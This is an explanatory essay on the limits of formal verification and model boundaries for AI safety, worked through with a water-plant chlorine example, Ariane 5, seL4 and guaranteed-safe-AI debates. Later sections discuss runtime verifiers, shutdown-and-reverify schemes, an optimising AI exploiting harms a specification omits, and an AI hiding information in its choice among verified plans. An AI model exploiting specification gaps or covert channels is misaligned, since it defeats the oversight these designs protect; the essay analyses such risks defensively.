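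Benveniste and colleagues also give a rule for removing a variable from a contract. The new assumption keeps only the runs that were acceptable for every value of the variable, and the new guarantee allows any run that was possible for at least one value. If the old assumption was "few leaves, or the filter is running", removing the filter variable reduces it to "few leaves". The smaller contract requires more of its surroundings but is still valid for any component that doesn't use the variable. The rule is a principled way to shrink a model, but it applies only to variables that somebody included in it.

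### When two components depend on each other

Suppose a second controller flushes the pipes, which also changes the chlorine level. The dosing controller guarantees that chlorine stays in the safe band if flushing is moderate, and the flushing controller guarantees that flushing stays moderate if chlorine is in the safe band. The formula for combining contracts implies only that both guarantees hold or both fail. Both can fail without either controller breaking its contract, because if the chlorine leaves the band just as the flushing valve opens wide, neither controller's assumption holds.

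Proofs by induction over time can rule out the joint failure. Each guarantee must extend one step further than its assumption: if flushing has been moderate up to step t, the chlorine is in the band up to step t+1, and vice versa. Both guarantees must also hold at the start. Any first failure would then require an earlier failure by the other component, so no first failure can occur. The argument fails if each controller reacts to the other within the same step.

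### Computing the assumption instead of guessing it

Engineers usually write the assumption first and then try to prove the guarantee. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002) reversed the order. Their program takes a component and a safety property and determines whether the property holds in every environment, in none, or only in some. In the third case, it computes an assumption that is satisfied by exactly those environments in which the property holds. This is called the *weakest assumption* because it excludes no environment in which the component would be safe.

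The method works backwards from failure. The program combines the component with the property and marks every state in which the property has failed. It then marks every state from which the component could reach failure by internal steps that the environment can't prevent. If the starting state is marked, the component can fail in any environment. Otherwise, the assumption forbids exactly the sequences of environment actions that might lead to a marked state.

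Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried this on software for an experimental Mars rover. A developer suspected that one part could read a shared variable too early but couldn't produce an example. The program computed that the rest of the software had to take a lock before reading the variable and hold it until clearing the variable, and the design met this requirement. In another test, the computed assumption was less strict than the one the researchers had expected. One step of the method can take exponential time in the worst case, though this didn't happen in their tests.

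The same backwards reasoning works for the water plant. The lowest safe level is 0.2, and the next level after it is 0.1 + 0.5 + w, which is at least 0.2 if w is at least −0.4. The highest safe level is 4.0, and the next level after it is 2.0 + 0.5 + w, which is at most 4.0 if w is at most 1.5. So every level in the safe band leads to another level in the band exactly when

−0.4 ≤ w ≤ 1.5.

If the chlorine starts at 1.0, the weakest assumption of all is looser, because an occasional large loss does no harm. The chlorine stays safe exactly when the sum

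w(t) + ½w(t−1) + ¼w(t−2) + ...

stays between −0.8 and 3.0, where the sum goes back to the first step. One step of the leaf storm contributes −0.6, which is acceptable. Two steps contribute −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9, which isn't.

The engineers can define w as whatever is left over after accounting for the old chlorine and the dose. Leaves, spills, pipe walls and anything nobody has thought of then all affect the chlorine through w. So the engineers don't have to work out which outside variables are relevant, only whether everything together could ever remove more than 0.4 per step. They derived that limit from the proof, without modelling how leaves affect chlorine. Checking whether the limit holds still requires evidence about the river, and is no easier than showing that the plant is safe, because the weakest assumption holds exactly when the plant is safe.

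### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number no longer fit. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off and kept running only because Ariane 4 had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown.

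The engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4. But the partners in the Ariane 5 project agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody checked the reasoning against that trajectory.

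Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that the unacceptable mistake was reusing the software without a precise statement of its limits. They propose a line of code stating the largest acceptable value, and think this would probably have prevented the crash because reviewers would have checked that limit against the new rocket.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that the proposed line was wrong. It took an integer as input, but the failure occurred during conversion to an integer, and the line would also have accepted any negative number. He also doubted that the developers would have written down a condition they considered improbable, or that reviewers at the supplier could have checked it without the trajectory. Jézéquel answered that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington thought, and Meyer denied claiming that only contracts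 could have found the flaw.

The inquiry's findings partly support both sides. The board wrote that a declaration of the unit's limits "would have served to identify any non-compliance with the trajectory of Ariane 5". But someone who knew the trajectory would have had to read the declaration, and the supplier didn't know the trajectory. A contract would most likely have worked if the company responsible for the whole rocket had been required to show that its flight met every supplier's assumptions. The board also found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, with or without a contract.

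### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is the core of an operating system, the part that keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code behaves exactly as specified, and they publish what the proof takes for granted. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually candid.

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the code correctly | No longer needed on some processors, where a tool checks the translated program |
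| About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct | Still assumed, after manual review |
| The code that starts the system, about 1,200 lines, is correct | Still assumed, though the developers verified the design of an earlier version |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Still assumed |
| Software manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Still assumed, after manual review |
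| Memory behaves in a standard way while the core runs | Partly proved, but people had to list the necessary conditions |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | Left to whoever builds the system |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Known to be false, because it omits timing |

Attacks on ordinary computers have violated two of these assumptions. In 2014, researchers showed that reading some rows of memory very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which violates the assumption about hardware. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, use timing to read other programs' secrets, and such a leak is an omitted harm, like the lead in the water.

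seL4's developers report no failures of functional correctness in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including code that depends on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. That is good evidence for the proof, and it suggests that people looking for remaining faults should start with the assumptions.

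Inside the C code, a tool checks that the list of assumptions is complete. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, explains that every function the core calls must have either a proof or an explicit assumption, and that the whole proof fails otherwise. No tool checks that the assumptions about the physical machine are complete. The developers write of the conditions on memory that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

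### Watching an assumption while the system runs

Engineers can monitor an assumption they can't prove. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest monitoring computed assumptions and triggering warnings or special behaviour when the environment violates them. At the water plant, a monitor can calculate w from two successive readings and the dose, then check whether it lies in the permitted interval.

The backup has to act in time. After the first step of the leaf storm, the chlorine is at 0.4, and a dose of at least 0.6 keeps the next level at or above 0.2. But if the reading arrives one step late, the chlorine is already at 0.1 when the backup takes over. A single loss of 0.9 would also lower it from 1.0 to 0.1 before even a perfect monitor could react.

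*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design called *black-box simplex* that takes this into account. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier accepts the advanced controller's action only if the cautious one could still recover afterwards, so the verifier can check as few as two steps at a time. Recovery still depends on an assumption about how bad the next steps can be, but that assumption can be weaker. With the chlorine at 0.4, a backup that can dose 2.0 tolerates a loss of 2.0 in the next step, whereas the usual dose of 0.5 tolerates only 0.5.

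The backup must also not rely on the assumption that failed. On Ariane 5, the software detected the failed conversion and shut its unit down, as the specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, and an identical spare is a sensible defence against those.

A monitor can check only what its instruments measure. If the chlorine sensor sticks at 1.0, the calculated disturbance is zero at every step, so the monitor can't distinguish a broken sensor from a river with no disturbances. Assumptions about hypothetical behavior are also hard to check. A bound on the gain of the pipe walls covers every possible sequence of chlorine levels, but the monitor observes only the one that occurs. The same limits apply to a car that must detect when it is leaving its operational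 design domain.

### Contracts for components that learn

For a neural network, the hard part of a contract to write is usually the assumption, A. A supplier can test that a network accurately reads chlorine test strips in photographs like those it learned from, but "like those it learned from" doesn't define a set of runs. The assumption is easier to write when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The 2026 certificates for neural pendulum controllers amount to such contracts, with A limiting the starting position, the starting speed and the unmodelled torque. Delgrange's delivery robot could also check its assumption, which would be that it is on a certified route.

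Another approach is to enforce the guarantee from outside, so that the network needs no contract of its own. The verifier at the plant can let the AI system choose any dose within a range and block the rest. A wider range for the AI system leaves a narrower one for the river. Every level in the safe band leads to another exactly when

lowest dose + lowest w ≥ 0.1 and highest dose + highest w ≤ 2.0.

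With the dose fixed at 0.5, the plant tolerates disturbances from −0.4 to 1.5. If the AI system may choose any dose between 0.4 and 1.7, the plant tolerates only −0.3 to 0.3. The company can therefore calculate how much tolerance it loses by widening the range of doses the system may choose. But blocking bad doses doesn't help if a network also supplies the chlorine readings and misreads the test strips, because the verifier would check the doses against the wrong chlorine level.

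### Assumptions that nobody wrote

Garlington points out that programmers write conditions for events they consider reasonably likely. To show that code changes nothing it shouldn't, they would in theory need a condition for every piece of data the code doesn't use, and nobody writes those. Leaving a condition out of A also strengthens the contract's guarantee. If A has no limit on leaves, the guarantee formally covers a river full of them, and the proof still succeeds if the plant model contains no leaves either.

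The plant's computed interval avoids this problem for influences on the chlorine, because w includes all of them by definition. But the contract still relies on assumptions that connect its variables to the town, such as that x is the chlorine in the water people drink. The sensor may be near the plant, while water in a dead-end street can stand in the pipes for days and lose most of its chlorine, even if the disturbance at the sensor stays between −0.4 and 1.5 the whole time.

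## Does the safety conclusion survive when the model is enlarged?

Engineers who suspect that they have left something important out of the model, such as the iron pipes or the dead-end streets, can add it and check whether the safety proof still works. A conclusion that still holds after many such additions seems more trustworthy than one that nobody has tested this way, though how much more trustworthy depends on why it held.

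### When a proof carries over

Engineers sometimes don't need to rerun the verifier after enlarging the model. *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (Grumberg and Long, 1994) compares two models using a *simulation*, in which the smaller model can match whatever the larger one does to the variables they share. A sound abstraction without probabilities also meets this condition.

If such a matching exists, every claim about all possible runs that holds in the smaller model also holds in the larger one. Examples of such claims are "the chlorine never leaves the safe band" and "after falling to 0.2, the chlorine always returns to at least 0.35 within two steps".

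A claim that something *can* happen in a small model may be false in a larger one. Suppose a chlorine level of 1.5 would kill a resistant microbe. In the plant's model, three disturbances of +0.3 in a row can raise the level from 1.0 to 1.525. But if the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 in a larger model that includes the river, the level never rises above 1.2.

Now add the iron pipes. If d(t) is their reaction, the equation becomes

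x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5 + w(t) + d(t).

The old model allowed any total disturbance between −0.3 and 0.3, so the old proof carries over exactly when w + d stays in that range. If the river removes at most 0.1 per step and the pipes at most 0.15, the total loss is at most 0.25, and the old proof holds without further checks. If the river can remove 0.3, the total loss can reach 0.45, and the old proof no longer applies.

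The conclusion can still be true when the old proof fails. If the pipes removed only 0.05, the total loss could reach 0.35, more than the old model allowed, but a new proof would show that the chlorine stays above 0.3. The worst cases also don't always coincide. If cold water slows the pipe reaction and the river's largest losses come in winter, the total loss may never reach the sum of the two worst cases.

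Grumberg and Long also describe how to cover every environment by letting the surroundings send any input at any step. A claim proved this way still holds whatever is later added outside the component, as long as the addition acts only through the component's listed inputs. At the plant, this would mean putting no limit on w, and the proof would fail. The method also would not cover a worn dosing pump, which changes the component itself.

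### Adding one thing at a time

When the theorem doesn't apply, engineers can test the conclusion by adding one outside variable or actor to the model, running the verifier again, and recording whether the conclusion holds and how much margin remains. Then they remove the addition and try the next one. The table shows this test for the original plant, whose safe floor is 0.2, with invented figures for the roof, the operator and the pump.

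| Addition | Chlorine lost per step | Lowest level | Above 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | yes |
| A dark roof warms the tank | 0.01 | 0.38 | yes |
| An operator trims the dose after complaints about taste | 0.05 | 0.30 | yes |
| A worn pump delivers too little | 0.06 | 0.28 | yes |
| Pipe walls take up chlorine | 0.15 | 0.10 | no |
| Lead dissolves from old pipes | 0 | 0.40 | yes |

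The margins show a combined risk that can't be seen from the yes-or-no answers. The roof, the operator and the pump are each harmless alone, but they lower the minimum by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12 respectively. These reductions add up to 0.24, more than the margin of 0.20, so the plant fails if all three occur at once.

Lead passes verification because the specification still covers only chlorine. So each time the engineers add a variable to the model, they should also ask whether it matters in itself. If it does, they have to add it to the specification before running the verifier again.

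Twenty candidate additions give 190 pairs and about a million combinations in all, so it makes sense to have a program search for the most damaging combination. The search needs a plausible limit on the strength of each addition, because a large enough leak would invalidate any proof. It should try delays as well as losses, since a sensor reading that arrived one step late was enough to destabilise the controller that corrected deviations too strongly.

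### Robust theorems

Biologists have argued about a similar test since the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) explained that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. He proposed instead building several simple models, each with different simplifications. He called a result that they all share a *robust theorem*.

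He also gave an example of a result that isn't robust. In a simple model of population growth, animals that breed faster have a smaller average population, because their numbers also crash faster when food runs short. Adding one term for predators can reverse this. Suppose there is food for K animals, the population's growth rate is r, and predators remove a fraction p of it per unit of time. With a steady food supply the population settles at

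K(1 − p/r).

If K is 100 and p is 0.2, a growth rate of 0.4 gives 50 animals and a growth rate of 0.8 gives 75, so the faster breeders now have the larger population.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) examines a result that survives when the model is enlarged. In the standard model of predators and prey, a pesticide that kills both species increases the proportion of prey. The average number of predators per prey animal is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b measures how well predators turn food into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. If modellers add a limit on how many prey the land can support, the populations no longer oscillate forever, but the pesticide still increases the proportion of prey, even if the model also lets predators get full.

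Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to treating agreement among models as evidence. As Weisberg reports their argument, a result shared by several models is sure to be true only if at least one of the models is true, and Levins's models were all simplifications. The objection is serious for safety engineers because if five teams model the plant and all leave out the pipe walls, their agreement is no evidence about the walls.

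Weisberg replies that robustness analysis establishes a conditional claim, namely that the result follows if a certain causal structure is present and nothing else interferes. We need observation to find out whether the structure is present. The plant's contract is also conditional, and its condition is that the total disturbance stays within limits. Levins similarly described the aim of the method as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing".

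### What lies beyond the boundary of a carbon footprint

Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, is one of the few fields where people have measured what a boundary leaves out. Analysts have to stop somewhere, because the footprint of popcorn, for example, includes the corn, the tractor that harvested it, the steel in the tractor, and so on.

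ISO (2006), the international standards body, sets rules in its standard 14044 for when analysts can stop adding inputs to a life cycle assessment. Portail Qualité's *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) still lists the standard as current, with two amendments. Analysts may use cut-offs based on mass, energy and environmental significance. For example, they can include all inputs that together make up more than a chosen percentage of the product's mass. According to the standard, mass alone can miss important inputs, and analysts must report how the cut-off affects the result. But they can't know that the omitted inputs make up less than 1 percent of a total without estimating the total. According to *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* (Suh, Lenzen and colleagues, 2004), analysts typically don't make cut-off decisions on a scientific basis.

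Economists' *input-output tables* provide an estimate of the total. They record how much each industry buys from every other. If A is the table of purchases per dollar of output and Q lists each industry's direct emissions per dollar, total emissions per dollar are

Q(I + A + A² + A³ + ...) = Q(I − A)⁻¹.

The terms stand for the producer, its suppliers, their suppliers and so on, and the right-hand side is the sum of the infinite series. The *truncation error* is the share of this sum that an analyst misses by stopping after the first few terms. *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) found that this error can be around 50 percent. Lenzen's related chapter, *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, reports that an analysis of about 10,000 supply chains captures only 50 to 80 percent of the total.

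Widening the boundary can also make an estimate worse. In *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017) invented an economy with five processes in which a kilogram of popcorn causes 3.55 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. Leaving out corn farming gives an estimate of 2.36, about a third too low. Filling the gap with an average for all agriculture gives 5.87, about two thirds too high, because the average includes wheat, which pollutes far more than corn in this economy.

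Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accepted the mathematics but argued that real industries depend on one another much more than those in the example. When they strengthened the links, leaving out the corn caused roughly twice as much error as before, and more than using the average did. They measure the strength of the links by the ratio of each layer of suppliers to the one before it, far up the supply chain. This ratio is 0.12 in the popcorn economy, 0.39 in Rwanda and 0.70 in Britain. If every layer were 0.70 times the previous one, an analyst who stopped after three layers would miss 0.70³, or 34 percent, of the total, and would need 13 layers to miss less than 1 percent. At 0.12, the analyst would miss only 0.2 percent after three layers.

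Estimates of truncation error for real products vary widely. *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases* (Agez, Wood and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier figures from 2 percent, for missing services alone, to more than 100 percent for some renewable energy. In that study, correcting a whole database raised the climate impact of its processes by a median of 7 percent and an average of 14 percent. Agez and colleagues expect further corrections to raise it more. *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018) found that such estimates depend on modelling choices and that stricter cut-offs reduce the error only a little.

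The input-output method can include inputs the analyst never thought of, typically research and business services. *Hybrid LCA for sustainable transitions* (Hagenaars, Heijungs and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples and distinguishes such inputs from known ones that lack data. An analyst who overlooks these services when studying a battery factory can still include them by using the average purchases of electrical manufacturers. This works because statisticians record what whole industries buy, but nobody keeps a similar table of everything that affects the chlorine in a town's water.

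An input-output table that covers every purchase can still leave out a harm. Hagenaars and colleagues cite a comparison in which metals accounted for 99 percent of the toxic damage to ecosystems in a detailed product database, but only 33 percent in input-output data. The figures differed partly because the input-output data lacked some pollutants.

### Why a stable result isn't a proof

If the engineers enlarge the original plant model step by step and keep each addition, the safety conclusion can stay the same through many additions and then reverse. A footprint, by contrast, usually grows a little with each addition, so an analyst can watch the increases shrink.

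| Model | Lowest chlorine |
|---|---|
| Chlorine only | 0.40 |
| Add the river's temperature, which reaches 20°C | 0.40 |
| Add slime on the pipe walls, which breaks loose above 25°C and then uses up 0.2 per step | 0.40 |
| Add a power station upstream, which can warm the river by 6°C | heads towards 0 |

The first two additions don't reduce the margin. With the third, the river reaches 26°C, the slime breaks loose, and the total loss can reach 0.5 per step. That cancels the dose, so the chlorine halves at every step and soon falls below 0.2.

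Testing each addition separately would have missed the problem. The slime has no effect in a river that stays below 25°C, and the power station has no effect in a model without slime. Each addition alone leaves the margin at 0.20, so the sum of their separate effects is zero. Testing pairs would find the problem, but only if both the slime and the power station were on the list of additions to test.

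Choosing the additions at random gives a limited guarantee. If the engineers test 100 additions drawn at random from a long list and none overturns the conclusion, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the additions on the list would overturn it when added alone. The guarantee doesn't cover combinations of additions or variables that aren't on the list.

### Asking AI systems for missing variables

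An AI system could help lengthen the list by reading the plant's model, proposing additions such as the slime and the power station, and writing each one as an equation for the verifier to check. The engineers could benefit without trusting the system. If a proposed addition breaks the proof, they can measure whether the river really gets that warm, and a foolish proposal would only waste some of their time.

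They would have to trust it much more if it reported that nothing was missing. One check is to take a detailed model, delete variables known to matter, and count how many the AI system proposes to put back. Another comes from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one AI system finds 20 variables that affect the result and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two systems have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing.

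This estimate assumes that the two systems search independently, which is doubtful if they learned from much the same text. If 14 of the variables were in common, the estimate would be about 21, the number they had already found, and the engineers might conclude that the list was complete. But the overlap could be large only because both systems were trained on text about the same variables, and both lists would omit a reaction that nobody has written about.

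## What would a conservative boundary look like, and what would it cost?

Engineers who can't list every variable missing from the model could still avoid assuming that the missing ones are harmless. With a conservative boundary, they would allow everything outside the model to vary freely and require the proof to hold however it varies.

### Letting the outside vary

At the water plant, this means removing the limits on the disturbance w. An unlimited disturbance could remove all the chlorine, whatever dose the AI system chooses, so the verifier can't prove that the level stays above the safe minimum of 0.2.

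The verifier can still prove that the AI system never orders a dose above 1.7, since that doesn't depend on the river, but it can't prove anything about the water from that limit alone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 specifications like this one, which hold in all possible worlds, for components such as sensors.

Every useful guarantee about the chlorine therefore needs some limit on outside disturbances. The AI system has to choose each dose before it knows the next disturbance, w. If w can be anything from −W to W, the next level can land anywhere in an interval 2W wide, but the safe band from 0.2 to 4.0 is only 3.8 wide. No controller can guarantee safety if W is more than 1.9. Below that, the company can tolerate larger disturbances by using extra chlorine or a better controller.

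| Limit on w in either direction | Smallest constant dose that works | Usual chlorine level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 1.9 | none, so the dose must respond to an accurate reading at every step | 2.1 |
| above 1.9 | none | no guarantee possible |

Extra chlorine also forms more by-products, so a larger margin against microbes can use up the margin against cancer.

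Free variation is even more restrictive when the outside includes people. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model has to cover the human social world, because many of the unforeseen effects of AI occur there. Physicists can state fairly precisely where a theory applies. Newton's mechanics, for example, works far below the speed of light. Theories of human behaviour have unclear limits and predict little, so Worden expects a model that allows for this uncertainty to block more of an AI system's actions.

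Suppose the plant's specification is about illness instead of chlorine. Residents who dislike the taste of the water might drink from untreated wells. If the model sets no limit on how many do, no dosing schedule can be proved to meet the specification. The engineers could assume that few residents will use the wells, but they would need evidence for that. Or they could return to a specification about chlorine, which is easier to prove but omits the illness. Being conservative about omitted influences thus gives engineers a reason to write narrower specifications, which omit more harms.

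### Ranges of probability and short guarantees

Engineers can also use a set of probabilities, which is less extreme than free variation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this for cases where nobody can justify a single figure. Suppose the engineers don't know how likely a leaf storm is in any given hour, but are sure that the chance never exceeds 1 in 100,000, whatever has happened before. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one storm in a year is at most

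1 − 0.99999^8760, or about 8.4 percent.

The proof has to use this worst case. It still depends on the limit of 1 in 100,000, and if the engineers raised that limit to 1, they would be back to free variation.

The plant can also tolerate larger losses if the guarantee covers a shorter period. Starting from a level of 1.0 with the original dose, it can withstand a loss of 0.8 if the guarantee covers one step, but only 0.4 per step if the guarantee has no time limit. Dalrymple and colleagues propose running an AI system for a fixed period, then shutting the operation down or switching it to a safe mode unless the system passes verification again.

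This works only if a safe mode exists. Stopping the doses would make the water unsafe within three steps, so the plant would need something like a sealed tank or a human operator ready to take over. Regular re-verification helps with the iron pipes, because engineers can measure the chlorine loss again each week and update the limit. It doesn't help with lead, because the plant could pass every weekly chlorine check for a year while people drank lead.

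### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for a model that may be wrong is (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. With hourly dosing and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound falls to about 37 percent after about six weeks. With an error rate ten times lower, it still falls to about 37 percent, but after 10,000 steps, or about 14 months.

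To get 99 percent over the same period, the engineers would need an error rate of about one in a million per step. Weekly re-verification doesn't improve the bound unless it makes errors in the model less likely.

The bound is pessimistic, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. It suits errors that can begin at any time, such as a storm stronger than the model allows. But a model that omits the town's lead pipes is wrong from the first step, so a single probability describes that error better.

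Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for such cases. They point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a verifier proves that the risk is one in a billion. The engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument fails and disaster follows is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the proved risk. Even a proof that the risk was zero would barely change the total risk.

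A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The analysis took about 30 steps and put the risk of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 percent chance that the analysis contained a mistake.

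The argument turned out to have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005 and found an even lower risk, but the collider had already been running for five years.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Proof checkers are very good at preventing mistakes in calculation, but they can't prevent mistakes in the model, like the one made in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that released much of the energy.

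Ord and colleagues warn that conservative estimates aren't enough. If engineers take the worst value of every variable on their list, a variable missing from the list can still cause a disaster. Widening the limit on w is a better kind of caution. Because w includes every influence on the chlorine, listed or not, a wider limit makes the argument itself less likely to fail.

Independent safety arguments also lower the risk. Suppose the company adds a sealed tank, and the safety argument for the tank also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the argument about the river. The chance that both fail is then 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to roughly 1 in 100 million. But both arguments are about chlorine, so neither reduces the risk from lead.

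### Has the difficulty only moved?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that a world model only moves the hard part of the problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, supports formal verification as one method among several. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he tells its advocates that "you've just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

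*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check its landing software for internal bugs, but this could not guarantee a safe landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

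Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a new virus harmless. He thinks this would take a simulation of the virus and an entire human body over several years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof doesn't need such precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. If none can, they don't need to simulate the rest of the body. This is an overapproximation, because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous. Ammann accepts that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The test still covers only human infection, so a virus that destroyed wheat could pass.

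Ammann adds run-time monitoring as a second line of defence. She thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, as in power grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Replacing a hard question with a different one can be useful if the new one is easier to answer. At the plant, the original question was whether a complicated AI system would ever choose a dangerous dose. With a verifier, the question becomes whether the surroundings could ever remove more than 0.4 of chlorine per step, which engineers can measure without understanding the AI system. For an AI system that advises patients, the new question would be how any patient might react to any advice, which seems at least as hard as the old one.

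Because every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if nobody can build a good enough world model for some specification, presumably no method can guarantee that specification. This is a fair answer to a critic who thinks testing avoids the problem, since a test is informative only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

But the reply shows only that formal verification is no worse off than the alternatives, not that its assumptions are true. Even that comparison holds only for methods that offer the same guarantee. A randomised trial in 2,000 towns gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof, but it can detect an increase in outbreaks without anyone listing the causes. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so a company that can afford both has a good reason to use both.

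They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to be a serious danger must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This partly answers the worry that an AI system might deliberately seize control. But much harm can happen without an accurate model, as when lead dissolved into Washington's water without anyone predicting or intending it.

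Many current world models aren't built to let what lies outside their boundary vary in a controlled way. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that they predict well but often don't include their operating assumptions and limits of uncertainty. Engineers would have to add these first.

### Choosing among verified outputs

A verifier accepts every output that meets the specification, so something still has to choose among them. Suppose 1,000 plans for treating the water pass the chlorine proof. Ten of them save £50,000 a year by leaving out orthophosphate, the additive that Washington used to stop lead dissolving from its pipes. None of the others saves more than £20,000. A random choice would have a 1 percent chance of leaving out the orthophosphate, but an AI system that looks for the cheapest plan is certain to leave it out.

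The AI system doesn't need to intend harm or even represent lead. The specification blocks plans that save money by letting the chlorine fall too low, but not plans that save money by causing harms it omits, so the largest remaining savings are likely to come from those plans. The harder the AI system searches, the more likely it is to find them.

This also affects the formula from Ord and colleagues. The engineers might have estimated the 1 in 100 chance of harm from plans that people drew up without such a search. If an optimiser always finds the harmful plan whenever the argument has this gap, that chance rises to 1, and the total risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 even though the proof is the same.

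Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the problem as a case of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. They warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at optimising. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. This reduces the optimisation pressure on the chlorine limits, but the AI system would still look for cheaper plans.

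Another proposal, from Ammann, is to require a proof that a solution is the only one that meets the stated requirements. An AI system could then only give that solution or withhold it, so it couldn't hide information in its choice of solution. If that is too strict, engineers could instead limit how many solutions the system can choose from. Picking one of 1,000 plans can convey about 10 bits of information, compared with one bit for giving or withholding a unique solution.

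In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple describes how this might work for the design of a face mask. Engineers would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design was left. He estimates that tasks with such specifications account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP. Covering these tasks would be very valuable, but it would leave about nine tenths of the economy without this protection.

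A question can also have a unique correct answer and still be a bad question. If the water company asks for the cheapest plan that keeps the chlorine safe, the only correct answer leaves out the orthophosphate.

### Software first

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI programme towards problems with clearer boundaries. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it would no longer concentrate on controlling physical systems and would build tools for a wider range of tasks, including verifying software and hardware. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network.

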